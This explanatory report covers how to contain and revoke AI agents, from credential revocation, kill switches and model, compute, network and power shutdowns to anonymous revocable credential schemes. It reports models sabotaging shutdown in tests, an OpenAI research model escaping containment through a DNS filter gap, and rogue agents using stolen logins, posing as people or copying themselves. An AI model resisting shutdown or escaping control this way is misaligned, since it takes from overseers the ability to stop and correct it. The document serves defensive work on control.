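AI companies have already blocked agents by scaffold, mainly to enforce the terms of their subscriptions. In January 2026, Anthropic stopped outside coding tools such as OpenCode from using subscriptions to its Claude models. VentureBeat reports that these tools sent headers (information attached to each request) that made them look like Claude Code, Anthropic's own program. Anthropic said the tools caused bugs and unusual usage patterns that it could not diagnose. Users suspected the real reason was money. One estimated that a month of heavy use could easily cost more than $1,000 at metered prices, while the top subscription cost $200.

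Anthropic's filters also banned some users by mistake. By 10 January, an employee said that the company had lifted all known bans caused by the problem, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Meanwhile, OpenCode released a version that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions. This hardly mattered for Anthropic's purposes, but if the scaffold had been faulty in an emergency, it would have kept working with another company's model.

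In February, Google similarly cut off people who had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to its Antigravity coding platform. Varun Mohan, a Google DeepMind engineer, said the extra traffic had badly degraded the service and the company needed to shut off access quickly, VentureBeat reports. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, one user reported a ban for using extensions that only tracked his quota. Another said OpenClaw had fallen back on his Antigravity login without notifying him. Some users waited about two weeks before Google began lifting the bans automatically. Google kept the rule but promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

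Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic restored support for outside agent tools on paid plans, with a separate monthly credit. Anthropic's terms in November still barred developers from routing requests through their users' subscriptions, and the company reserves the right to enforce this without notice.

These blocks are good evidence that a company can quickly cut off a scaffold when it controls both the login and the model, but little evidence that thousands of independent services could do the same. They also show why a self-declared attribute is an unreliable way to select which agents to revoke, since OpenCode only had to copy some headers to pass as another program.

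### One company's kill switch

On 3 November 2026 CrowdStrike introduced an AI Kill Switch for companies that want to stop agents on their own systems. CrowdStrike (2026) advertises that it terminates malicious agents and prevents them from running again anywhere in the organisation. But EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the launch version could only block an agent's access to its models through a connected gateway, and that the company had given no date for when it could terminate agents on individual machines. EconoTimes is probably right about the launch version, because the summary of CrowdStrike's own announcement also describes control over model access and a foundation for wider containment.

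An authorised administrator has to trigger CrowdStrike's kill switch, according to the press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026). Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research company Gartner, called such a switch an emergency brake that cannot undo what an agent has already done, and said its value depends on how quickly someone detects the problem and which systems it covers.

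A single company can avoid many of the difficulties of revoking all agents that share a model version or software. It can install monitoring software on its own machines and require all agents to use its gateway, so it doesn't need to rely on outside credentials. However, its shutdown switch does not stop the same faulty agent at another company unless that company also has a switch and decides to use it.

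### What breaks the selector

A condition can miss faulty agents even if every service applies it correctly. For example, when a company fine-tunes a model by training it further on its own data, the resulting copy has new weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) and a new hash. The copy may keep the original's flaw, but a condition naming the original does not match it. Nobody can tell from the new hash which model the copy came from, so the credential has to name the base model separately. If anyone can download the base model, the person who fine-tuned the copy may be the only one who knows which model it came from.

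With model routing, the model an agent uses can change from one request to the next. Chan and colleagues note that one system can use several models, and a product may send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model. A credential that names only the cheap model is then wrong for the hard requests. Listing every model the agent might use solves this, but revoking all agents that list a faulty model would then include some that have never used it.

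False attributes are a bigger problem when the operator is hostile. Attestation prevents an agent from misreporting its software, but it is less reliable if the operator has physical access to the machine. In the 2025 TEE.fail attack, researchers extracted attestation keys from fully patched Intel machines by tapping the connection to memory. Someone with such a key can sign false statements about what a machine is running. Attestation from a large cloud company, whose customers cannot touch the hardware, is therefore stronger evidence than attestation from an operator's own server.

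Agents that modify their own software can drop out of the group selected for revocation, even when no one intends to deceive. If an agent rewrites part of Loop 2.2, the modified software's hash won't appear in any publisher's table, but the flaw may still be there. An issuer can close this gap by making the credential lapse whenever the software changes, but this also interrupts agents whose changes are harmless.

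*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes tracking descent as well as content. Each modified version becomes a new generation with its own number and a recorded parent. If the issuer revokes an ancestor, every generation whose authority depends on it loses that authority, including any that was offline at the time and tries to act later. A descendant can continue only with a new grant from an independent source. In the example, revoking authority at the Loop 2.2 generation would also stop its rewritten descendants, regardless of their hashes.

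Forks and rollbacks need extra rules. If an agent with permission to spend 100 units creates two modified copies and each inherits the full permission, together they can spend 200. Zhu and Wang's system makes the copies share the unspent amount and retires the original in the same step, so that a crash cannot leave old and new versions both active. When an operator restores an earlier version, it has the same code and hash as a generation the issuer may already have revoked. The system therefore gives the restored copy a new generation number and requires a new decision about its permission instead of reinstating the old one.

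The prototype made the expected decision in all 64 replays of 32 test cases. Zhu and Wang tried it with one modified agent from each of two existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself. The guarantees hold only if the record of descent is complete and every protected action passes through a checkpoint the agent cannot alter. A company could meet these conditions for agents on its own servers, but a person who copies an agent to a private machine can leave the copy out of the record. The prototype also does not verify callers' identities.

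Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with no software in common can still fail together if they copy one another more under stress. In their model, if each agent passes on a share λ of its peers' average harm, the population's average harm rises by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.2 in calm conditions to 0.6 in a crisis, average harm doubles, even though no model, package or scaffold is at fault. Revoking a software version does not reduce this risk, but it can be reduced by dividing the agents into groups that do not interact and do not all come under stress at once.

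## Cutting off credentials compared with stopping computers or networks

Revoking an agent's credential blocks it from services that check the credential but leaves it running. It can still use services that don't check and do any work that needs no outside service. Stopping it altogether requires acting on the software, computers or networks it uses.

### Six places to halt an agent

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) distinguishes an agent's model from the program that runs it. When a model "sends" an email, it only produces a request to send it. The program holds the email account and sends the message, often from a different company's server. Perez lists six places where someone can halt such a system.

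| Site | Usually controlled by | What a halt achieves | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Model provider | The model produces nothing further | Instructions it has already issued |
| Tool interfaces | Deployer | The agent loses a tool or service | The program, which may retry or find another route |
| Program's server | Deployer or cloud company | The program stops | The model, and any copy of the program started elsewhere |
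| Model's servers | Model provider | The model stops answering requests | The program, and tool calls it has already made |
| Chips | Chip maker or regulator | The model loses its processors | Chips already sold, if the only control is on exports |
| Power | Utility or data centre | The machines stop | Effects on other systems; the logs may be damaged |

Perez does not treat the list as complete and notes that the July intrusion revealed another site, the package service that the agents used as a message board.

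Credential revocation acts mainly at the tool interfaces, where it lets an issuer block an agent from many services at once. The same revocation can also stop the agent's program if a cloud company checks the credential before running it, and stop the model's output if the model provider checks the credential before answering.

Network filtering blocks connections between sites. A cloud company, an internet provider or the receiving service can drop traffic to or from an address, and a domain registry can stop a domain name from resolving. The agent keeps running, but without the blocked connection.

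All these controls work better outside the agent than inside it, because cancelling an account or cutting a connection takes effect whatever the model writes. Perez cites experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, and most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. These tests were contrived, and Perez reports a rate of about 16 per cent in a more realistic benchmark. Either rate is too high for a control that depends on the model's compliance.

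Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reports of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing had stopped the system. That figure is a poor guide to agents because the reports include deepfakes and biased risk scores. The cases where a stop was possible but absent are more relevant. In those, people usually lacked the technical means to stop agentic systems, whereas for informational and economic harms they usually lacked the legal authority.

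### Halting the model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's precautions from training to public release, including a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research job that draws output from a model, and output also stops if the system fails.

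*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room works. A monitoring system sends it the suspect job's identifier. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. Cutting off a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay.

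This is credential revocation inside one company. Each job has an identifier, a central authority withdraws permission, and the model's servers act as the relying service. It is about as fast as Deochake's heartbeat credentials, which took 39 seconds. An outbreak that doubles every 30 minutes grows by 1.4 per cent in 35 seconds, but one spreading at the Slammer worm's early rate would grow about 17-fold.

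Unlike an issuer on the open web, OpenAI controls every server that has to obey and can refuse any job without an identifier. The 35-second figure applies only to research. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for taking models down.

A provider's halt can also fail. In September 2026 TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that a research model had got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September and that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models offline. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The exposure window therefore no longer includes time for a human to decide. This is reasonable for a training job because a false alarm wastes only computing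 time.

Halting public access to a model is much less precise when the provider knows too little about its users. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. A credential that recorded nationality would have let most American users continue, but they would have had to prove their nationality to use a chatbot.

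### Halting computers

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists four kinds of measure for an emergency shutdown and describes the list as a first attempt. All three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

1. Find the hardware on which the rogue AI is running, for example by tracing its IP address.
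2. Slow its spread, partly through strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and platforms for hiring freelancers.
3. Prepare last-resort shutdown measures.
4. Build circuit breakers into the stock market, power grid and supply chains, so that a failure in one part does not bring down the rest.

Credentials belong under the second measure. The first is the most difficult, although authorities can find the AI and switch it off with little technical trouble if it is in a few data centres. If it has spread to personal computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), Barnett and colleagues think tracking it down may be effectively impossible. As last resorts, they suggest researching shutdowns of parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, and cyber weapons. They do not know whether any of these would work.

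Requiring chips to have a renewable licence would be a less drastic control. Perez cites a 2024 proposal by Aarne, Fist and Withers for a security module that lets a chip run only while it has a valid licence key, which must be renewed periodically. Petrie and Aarne describe a related design from 2025, in which built-in software needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Unlike existing export controls, which govern who can acquire a chip, a licence would determine whether it keeps running.

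Licences involve the same trade-off as credentials that expire. With 30-day licences, a chip would run for another 15 days on average after the authority stopped renewing them. If licences lasted only five minutes, a failure at the renewal service could shut down whole data centres. When a licence expires, the chip also stops all its other work, including work for customers unconnected with the agent.

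The technology is also immature. Barnett and colleagues rated controls applied at data centres as ready to use in 2025, but gave controls built into chips and controls on consumer computers their lowest rating, which they define as lacking even a working prototype.

Cutting the power stops any computer, whatever software it runs. At a large data centre, however, the operator has to cooperate, because batteries and generators take over when the grid supply fails. The agent's program and any model weights stored on disk survive, so the agent can start again when the power returns. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests that machines restart in a diagnostic "safe mode" and stay in it until somebody has checked that the threat has gone.

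His framework ranks containment measures by the harm they cause to everyone else. At the lowest level, responders disrupt at most one data centre. At the next, they shut down groups of data centres, cloud regions or parts of the network. At the highest, they cut off power and production, which could deprive billions of people of medical care, food and water. He reserves this level for an imminent loss of human control over the world. He expects a big jump between the first two levels, because an incident that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many.

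### Filtering the network

The studies of worms showed that network operators can slow a fast outbreak without stopping any computers. However, the most effective filters in those studies recognised a worm by its traffic. An agent's requests are mostly encrypted web traffic, which looks much like everyone else's. Unless the traffic carries a readable mark, a network operator has to block by address or domain name, and an agent can change both.

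The Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008, is a better comparison than Slammer. Infected machines generated lists of domain names and contacted them for instructions. A coalition that included security companies and domain registries worked out the lists in advance and blocked or registered the names, even after a new version began generating 50,000 a day. This largely kept the worm's creators from controlling the infected machines, but millions stayed infected. An agent that runs its own model is harder to disable this way because it doesn't need to contact anyone for instructions.

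Filters can also have gaps. According to TechSpot, the model that escaped at OpenAI on 20 September found one in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. A filter around a single training environment is about the easiest kind to build, whereas one covering the public internet would have to allow far more traffic.

In 2025 Vermeer, of the research organisation RAND, assessed three global options for countering a rogue AI: an internet shutdown, high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and specialised AI tools. Vermeer found that shutting down all networks worldwide would be particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher, who summarises parts of this work, replies that partial shutdowns could still disrupt an AI, but accepts that the AI would probably keep spreading.

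One proposed tool is an AI that finds and deletes the rogue AI. Gruetzemacher warns that it would probably need as much freedom as its target, which would create a second control problem. Another proposed tool is "digital vermin", software that spreads quickly and competes with the rogue AI for computing power, though Vermeer was unsure that it could compete effectively. Both tools are hypothetical. Gruetzemacher would use them to remove an AI after containment, since neither immediately cuts off its computers, networks and power.

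### Four agents compared

Suppose the woman's shopping assistant malfunctions and keeps ordering bicycles. It runs on its deployer's servers and still presents its own credential. Every measure can stop it, so the measures differ mainly in how many other people they affect. The deployer can end that one instance without disturbing other customers. If the deployer doesn't respond, the issuer can revoke the credential almost as precisely. Revocation also works if the program switches to another company's model, as OpenCode did when Anthropic blocked it. Shutting down the server or blocking its address could cut off thousands of other shoppers.

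An agent that uses stolen credentials is harder to stop at the services it visits, because revoking its own credential doesn't block the stolen ones. Hugging Face revoked the stolen logins in July, but a victim can revoke only the logins it knows were stolen, and their real owners then need new ones. The model provider can stop the agent whichever login it holds, because the program soon runs out of instructions without new output from the model. But the provider first has to know which job to stop. OpenAI took hours in July to get from an alert to that decision, and halting the job in 35 seconds doesn't shorten that delay.

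An open-weight agent uses a model that anyone can download and run. If it runs on its owner's machine, there is no deployer or model provider to call. Revocation works only at services that require a credential. The internet provider can disconnect the owner's home, but this also disconnects everyone else living there, and the agent can keep working on data it already has. The owner can switch it off. If she means no harm, calling her may be the fastest solution, so here knowing her name speeds up containment. If she is hostile, someone else has to reach the machine to stop the agent.

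When an agent has copied itself onto machines rented from several cloud companies, each company has to find the copies on its own machines. Suppose there are 20 copies, and the companies have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the probability of finding all 20 is only 12 per cent. A single missed copy that doubled every 54 minutes, the pace suggested by the self-replication experiment of Air and colleagues, would become 20 copies again in under four hours. Raising the chance of finding each copy to 99 per cent raises the probability of finding them all to 82 per cent. A credential shared by all the rentals could make that difference, because finding one copy would lead to the rest. If the agent rented each machine through a different stolen account, the companies would have no shared credential to trace.

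The table compares the measures. Speed runs from the decision to act, and the entries for servers and power are estimates.

| Measure | Speed | Reach | Precision | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking the agent's credential | About 40 seconds with heartbeats; up to an hour with one-hour credentials | The agent with its own credential; the others only where services require one | One instance, or all that share an attribute | Easy, with a new credential |
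| Cancelling access to one tool or service | Seconds, if the service controls the login | Any of the four, at that service only | One account, possibly a victim's | Easy |
| Stopping model output | Up to 35 seconds in OpenAI's research systems | Both hosted agents; not open-weight agents running their own model | One job, if the provider can identify it | Easy |
| Shutting down a server | Minutes | Both hosted agents; rented copies one machine at a time | One machine, possibly with many customers | Usually easy, but unsaved work may be lost |
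| Filtering the network | About an hour for many sites during Slammer | Any of the four, if their traffic crosses the filter | An address or domain that others may share | Easy |
| Refusing to renew a chip's licence | Up to the licence's full length | Only chips with the mechanism, so none of the four today | Everything running on the chip | Easy, with a new licence |
| Cutting power | Minutes at a cooperative data centre | Any of the four, if somebody can find the machines | Everything on the same supply | Power returns, but data or equipment may not survive |

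When the deployer is slow or absent, revocation is the best measure against an agent that presents its own credential. Stopping the model's output is better against an agent with stolen logins. In the other two cases, no measure is both fast and precise.

### Agents that carry no credential

Sceptics can argue that credentials are least useful against the most dangerous agents. An agent that is trying to escape control, or whose operator is malicious, will not present a credential that others can revoke. It can pose as a person, because websites have to admit people without asking for agent credentials. It can also log in with a stolen account, as the agents did in July. Revocation then stops only agents that identify themselves honestly, which their deployers could usually switch off anyway.

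A rogue agent still needs a model to produce its next step, a computer to run on and often money to pay for both. If model providers, cloud companies and payment companies all required a credential, an agent that discarded its credential would lose access to services it needs. There are far fewer of these companies than there are websites, and they already keep accounts for their customers. Barnett and colleagues include cloud computing and financial services among the places for strict identity checks.

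The strength of this reply depends on the service. It is strongest for model access when only the provider can run the agent's model, because the agent cannot act without that provider. Hosting is a weaker point of control, since an agent built on an open-weight model can run on a home computer or a hijacked one. Payment is weaker still, because sending spam and deleting files costs almost nothing. A thief's agent can also use a victim's accounts for model access, hosting and payment.

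These companies can already close a customer's account without a new credential, so the credential adds less than the reply suggests. As in the Drift example, it adds a single revocation that every company recognises, which could close an agent's cloud, model and payment accounts together even if they were under different names. That would help against agents copied across rented machines, provided that the companies checked who was behind each account before opening it.

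The sceptic is therefore right about an open-weight agent running on a home computer, and mostly right about stolen credentials. The objection fails for agents that depend on a hosted model or a rented computer, as long as the companies providing them require credentials. Agents seldom carry credentials today, so this reply describes what credentials could do more than what they already do.

### What a halt leaves behind

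Stopping an agent at any of the six sites does not undo what it has already done. Perez lists sent messages, orders, payments, calendar and database entries, and changed records. Actions still pending elsewhere can also go ahead, as the tests of revocation showed. If the shopping assistant has bought 12 bicycles, stopping it prevents more purchases, but the woman still has to ask for 12 refunds. A leaked medical record cannot be made private again, and unwinding a completed trade is slow, costly and often incomplete.

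A sudden halt can also do harm. Perez compares agents with chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can release heat and pressure that the running process contained. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a fixed order. An agent that is moving a company's database to a new server may have deleted half the old copy before finishing the new one. Cutting its access at that moment could leave the company without a complete copy. If an agent controls a water supply, somebody has to take over when it stops.

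How an agent is stopped also affects how well the damage can be repaired. Cutting the power can destroy the logs of what the agent did, while revoking its credential leaves them intact. Services that recorded the agent's identifier can then search for everything it ordered, posted or changed, even if its owner is still unknown. Each of the 12 bicycle sellers could find their sale this way, and a payment company that had not yet released the money could hold it.

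## Revoking an anonymous agent without naming its owner

An identifier that lets 12 bicycle sellers find a faulty agent's orders also lets them share records of everything else the agent has done. If a forum, a pharmacy and a marketplace all log "shopper-4:7f3a09", they can combine their records into a profile of the woman who owns the agent, and a single delivery address can identify her. Cryptographers have spent four decades designing credentials that prevent this, and several of these designs still allow revocation.

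Revocation should let services refuse an agent once the issuer revokes it, and refuse its principal's other agents too if the issuer thinks that necessary. Nobody should learn who the principal is, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. The agent's earlier actions should also stay unlinked, meaning nobody can tell that they came from the same agent.

### A different pseudonym at each service

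An agent can protect its owner by using a different pseudonym at each service. The Hashed User IDs mentioned earlier work this way, because Cloudflare hashes each username separately for each website. The woman's agent might appear as a91c on the forum and 5e07 on the marketplace, so neither site can find her in the other's records.

But if the forum catches a91c spamming, its warning is useless to the marketplace, where the agent uses a different pseudonym, so each service has to discover the fault for itself. An issuer that kept a table of all the pseudonyms could translate the warning, but it would then hold the profile that the pseudonyms are meant to prevent.

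### Anonymous credentials and group signatures

An agent with an anonymous credential can prove that the credential is valid without showing it. The agent uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It can prove this way that a trusted issuer signed the credential and that the credential has not expired. The proof looks different each time, so a service cannot use it to tell whether two visits came from the same agent.

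A group signature lets any member of a group sign on the group's behalf, and shows only that some member signed. The group could be all the agents that one issuer has approved. Ibraimi, Nikova and colleagues, in *An Identity-Based Group Signature with Membership Revocation in the Standard Model*, describe revocation as taking away one member's ability to sign without affecting the others. In many schemes, a manager can also open a signature to reveal who made it, but the methods below do not need this.

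A service cannot look up a credential on an ordinary revocation list if it never sees the credential. Either the agent must prove that its credential is not on the list, or the list must contain something the service can test.

### Accumulators

An accumulator combines a set of values into one short number, so that an agent can prove its value is in the set. In a common version, all arithmetic is modulo a large number whose factors only the issuer knows.

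1. The issuer gives each agent a prime number and publishes A, which combines all the valid primes. With three agents numbered 3, 5 and 7, A = g^(3·5·7) = g^105, where g is a public starting value.
2. Each agent holds a witness that combines everyone's primes except its own. Agent 5 holds w = g^21, and raising w to the power 5 gives A.
3. At a service, the agent proves in zero knowledge that it has a signed prime and a witness that fit A. The service learns neither number.
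4. To revoke agent 7, the issuer publishes A′ = g^15. Agent 5 works out its new witness as A′^3 / w^2 = g^45 / g^42 = g^3. Agent 7 would have to find a seventh root of g^15, which cryptographers believe is infeasible without the factors.

In other versions the issuer accumulates the revoked agents, and every other agent proves that its number is missing.

Services only need to fetch one new number, even if the issuer has revoked a million agents. According to *Scalable Group Signatures with Revocation*, signing and checking take a constant amount of computation, but every unrevoked member has to update after each change before signing again. After r revocations, this can take up to r exponentiations. If each exponentiation takes a millisecond, revoking 100,000 agents that share a faulty scaffold could stop every healthy agent from signing for up to 100 seconds.

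### Verifier-local revocation and EPID

Verifier-local revocation moves this work to the services. The issuer has a revocation token for each agent, and every signature the agent makes contains a disguised trace of that token. To revoke the agent, the issuer sends the token to the services, which test every incoming signature against every token they have received. Boneh and Shacham (2004), in *Group Signatures with Verifier-Local Revocation*, formalised the method and constructed signatures about as short as ordinary RSA ones. The issuer does not have to contact the remaining agents, which helps if many are offline when an emergency starts.

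The drawback is a slower check at every visit. In *A Group Signature Scheme with Efficient Verifier-Local Revocation Check*, Nakanishi, Sudarsono and colleagues (2009) note that earlier schemes needed a separate pairing, a fairly slow calculation on elliptic curves, for each revoked member. At a millisecond per pairing, a list of 1,000 revoked agents would add a second to every visit. The 2009 scheme computes the product of the pairings, which is faster than computing each one separately.

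A service that has stored old signatures can also test them against a newly received token to identify the agent's past visits. Libert and Vergnaud, in *Group Signatures with Verifier-Local Revocation and Backward Unlinkability in the Standard Model*, present a scheme that prevents this. Yue observes that some schemes with much faster checks do not prevent it, because they leave linkable parts in the signatures.

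Intel used a related method, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), to let processors prove that they were genuine without identifying themselves. Brickell and Li published it in 2007. It has three revocation lists:

- The key list contains secret keys that somebody has extracted from a chip. A service tests each signature against every key on the list.
- The signature list contains signatures from suspicious visits. Each chip has to prove, for every signature on the list, that it did not make it.
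- The group list contains whole groups that services should no longer accept.

The signature list would be the most useful for anonymous agents. A forum that receives spam already has the agent's signature and can send it to the issuer, who can list it without knowing whose it is. The agent that made the signature can then no longer complete the proof. Other agents still can, but their proofs get longer with each listed signature. The group list is a form of population-level revocation, so healthy agents would have to join a new group afterward.

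### BLAC and Nymble

Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials (BLAC), which Tsang, Au, Kapadia and Smith published in 2007, need no central party to decide whom to revoke. Every visit leaves a ticket, and each service keeps its own blacklist of tickets from bad visits. A visitor must prove that none of the blacklisted tickets are its own. Nobody can trace a ticket to its owner, even under a court order or for a bribe. A service can lift a quarantine by deleting the ticket from its blacklist.

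The proof gets longer as the blacklist grows, and the blacklist can grow very fast in an agent incident. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the July intrusion had left a ticket, Hugging Face would have had to list them all, because it could not tell which came from the same agent. At a millisecond per ticket, every later visitor would have needed almost 18 seconds to prove that none of the tickets was its own.

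The same researchers later designed PEREA, in which the proof covers only the visitor's last K visits, so the service has to blacklist a ticket before the visitor makes K more. If K is 100, a person might take a week to make that many visits, but an agent can make them in a second.

Nymble (2007), by Johnson, Kapadia, Tsang and Smith, lets websites block abusive users of Tor, a network that hides people's IP addresses, without blocking everyone on Tor. It is much faster but relies on two trusted parties.

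1. A user shows the first party, the Pseudonym Manager, something scarce such as her network address, and receives a pseudonym.
2. She takes the pseudonym to the Nymble Manager, which gives her a set of tickets for one website. With five-minute periods, she gets 288 tickets for the day.
3. If she misbehaves, the website sends her ticket to the Nymble Manager. It receives a seed from which it can compute her remaining tickets for that day, but not her earlier ones.
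4. The next day she gets new tickets, and the block ends.

The website only has to look up each ticket in a table. The Pseudonym Manager has the user's address but no record of which sites she visits, while the Nymble Manager has a record of the sites but not her address. If the two combine their records, they can identify her.

### A new tag for each period

Nymble's tickets are similar to tags of the form

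T = PRF(k, period)

where k is a secret key in the agent's credential. PRF is a pseudorandom function, which combines a key and an input into a value that looks random to anyone without the key. At each visit the agent shows T and proves in zero knowledge that it computed T from a key the issuer has signed. Suppose the issuer has a copy of each key but, as in Nymble, a separate organisation checks the owners.

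The woman's shopping agent starts spamming at 11:20, and the issuer revokes it at 12:10. With one-hour periods, the services see the following tags.

| Period starting | Tag | What the services see |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 7c1e | The forum and the marketplace both log 7c1e |
| 10:00 | e209 | The forum logs e209 |
| 11:00 | 51ab | Both log 51ab and receive spam |
| 12:00 | b8f4 | Both log b8f4, then refuse it from 12:10 |
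| 13:00 | 0d63 | Both refuse 0d63 |

The services can compare logs and tell that a single agent sent the spam to both of them at 11:00, but not that 7c1e, e209 and 51ab belong to the same agent. Shortening the period reduces how many visits they can link, but it also makes complaints harder to connect.

The forum sends the tag 51ab to the issuer, which computes each key's 11:00 tag until it finds a match. At a microsecond per tag, searching ten million keys takes at most ten seconds. The issuer then has three ways to revoke the agent.

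- If it publishes k, services can compute all five tags, so the whole morning becomes linkable.
- If it publishes only the tags from 12:00 onwards, the earlier periods stay unlinked. But a credential with 30 days left has 720 hourly tags. At 16 bytes each, revoking 100,000 such agents takes about 1.2 gigabytes.
- The agent can replace its key every hour with a hash of the previous one. Publishing the 12:00 key then lets services compute all the later keys but none of the earlier ones. Only the periods from 12:00 become linkable, and 100,000 such keys take up 1.6 megabytes.

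The third option is best for a permanent revocation. For a quarantine, the issuer can publish one hour's tag at a time, so the block lapses unless the issuer publishes another.

This method can also revoke the principal's other agents. The issuer puts the same key K in all of the principal's agent credentials and gives each agent a slot number n, so that each agent's tag is T = PRF(K, period, n). The tags look unrelated until the issuer publishes K, and then services can compute the tags for every slot. With 20 slots per principal, services have to compute 20 times as many tags, but nobody can run more than 20 agents on one key.

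The table compares the costs after r revocations. For EPID and BLAC, r counts listed visits, of which one agent may account for many.

| Method | What services receive | Main cost | Earlier visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulator | One new number | Up to r updates by each healthy agent | Unlinked |
| Verifier-local revocation | One token per agent | About r tests at every visit | Linkable, unless the scheme prevents it |
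| EPID signature list | One signature per bad visit | r proofs at every visit | Unlinked |
| BLAC | One ticket per bad visit | r proofs at every visit | Unlinked |
| Nymble | One seed per user | One lookup at every visit | Unlinked |
| Tags with a changing key | One key per agent | r calculations each period, then one lookup at every visit | Unlinked |

Tags with a changing key are the best of these for fast containment, since a service with 100,000 revoked keys needs only a tenth of a second of computing per period. However, the issuer could secretly link any agent's visits if services gave it their logs. BLAC avoids that risk but is too slow for a large incident.

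Short-lived credentials would avoid the need for revocation lists, but if the credentials are anonymous, the issuer does not know which agents to refuse when they ask for new ones.

### Proposals for AI agents

In 2024 Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which prove that the holder is a real person without revealing their identity. An issuer gives each person only one credential, and the holder has a different pseudonym at each service. Adler and colleagues suggested that people could also use these credentials to vouch for their AI agents. Chan and colleagues cite the idea as a way to show that a real person is responsible for an agent while revealing nothing else about that person.

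Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes a way to block one abusive user of an agent platform without identifying anyone. Web Bot Auth could identify the platform, but Cloudflare considers extending that protocol to individual users an unacceptable privacy risk.

Privacy Pass is a protocol in which a user receives a limited number of tokens, such as 100 an hour, and uses one for each request. Nobody can tell whose token it is, so nobody can cancel the rest of a misbehaving agent's supply. A newer design, the Anonymous Rate-limited Credential (ARC), produces many tokens from one credential, but nobody can revoke that credential either. In Cloudflare's tests, issuing a credential good for 1,000 uses took 1.35 milliseconds, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 separate tokens of one existing type.

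Cloudflare's solution requires the agent to present an extra token each time it uses its credential. The agent gets a replacement token only if the request is acceptable, and it cannot continue without one. This lets the site refuse the right agent, because that agent is still waiting for its token when the site decides.

One limitation of the method is that an agent has to finish a request at one site before starting another elsewhere. One site's refusal also cuts the agent off from every site that accepts the credential. Cloudflare sees this as a drawback because sites have different rules, but containment requires it. Finally, a site has to decide from a single request, while some attacks become apparent only over many.

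*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger, Katz and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies a scheme, ACT, that partly solves this last problem. Each credential has a hidden balance, and the site can deduct more credits for suspicious requests. If an agent has 100 credits and the site deducts 20 for each suspicious request, five of them end its access, even though none would have justified a ban alone. In Cloudflare's tests, the server took about 1.8 milliseconds to check and renew an ACT credential, so a million requests a second would occupy about 1,800 processor cores. The issuer and the site also have to share a secret key, which is practical for sites that use Cloudflare but not for the web as a whole.

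Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are developing a more open version called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), according to *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026). As Mozilla (2026) describes PACT, an Anchor, such as a VPN company that knows its subscribers, gives users endorsements. A Moderator, which controls access to one or more sites, exchanges an endorsement for a credential without learning which of its accepted Anchors supplied the endorsement. The Moderator revokes the credential by not returning an updated one, which cuts off access to all the sites it covers.

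*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, a July draft by Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), develops the design further. An agent can use its user's own credential, so the user bears the consequences if the agent misbehaves. This fits what Cloudflare calls the Intermediation Principle, which Rijo describes as keeping users accountable to sites even when an agent comes between them. But the site cannot tell from the credential whether the user or the agent is visiting, so cutting off the agent locks the user out too. The draft also allows separate Anchors and credentials for agents, which would be much better for containment.

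These designs have two serious weaknesses in an emergency. First, the Moderator has to act while the agent is waiting for its updated credential. If a forum notices spam ten minutes later, the agent already has the update, and nobody can pick it out from the other agents. A service that had logged a per-period tag could still report the agent.

Second, a revocation may not last. In *MoLE Protocols*, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) include a tag much like T, a pseudorandom function of the credential's secret and the current period. They use it only to stop an agent from using one endorsement twice in the same period. The tag changes each period, so a revoked agent whose underlying credential is still valid can apply again in the next one. They have not settled how long a period should be, and warn that short periods divide users into smaller groups.

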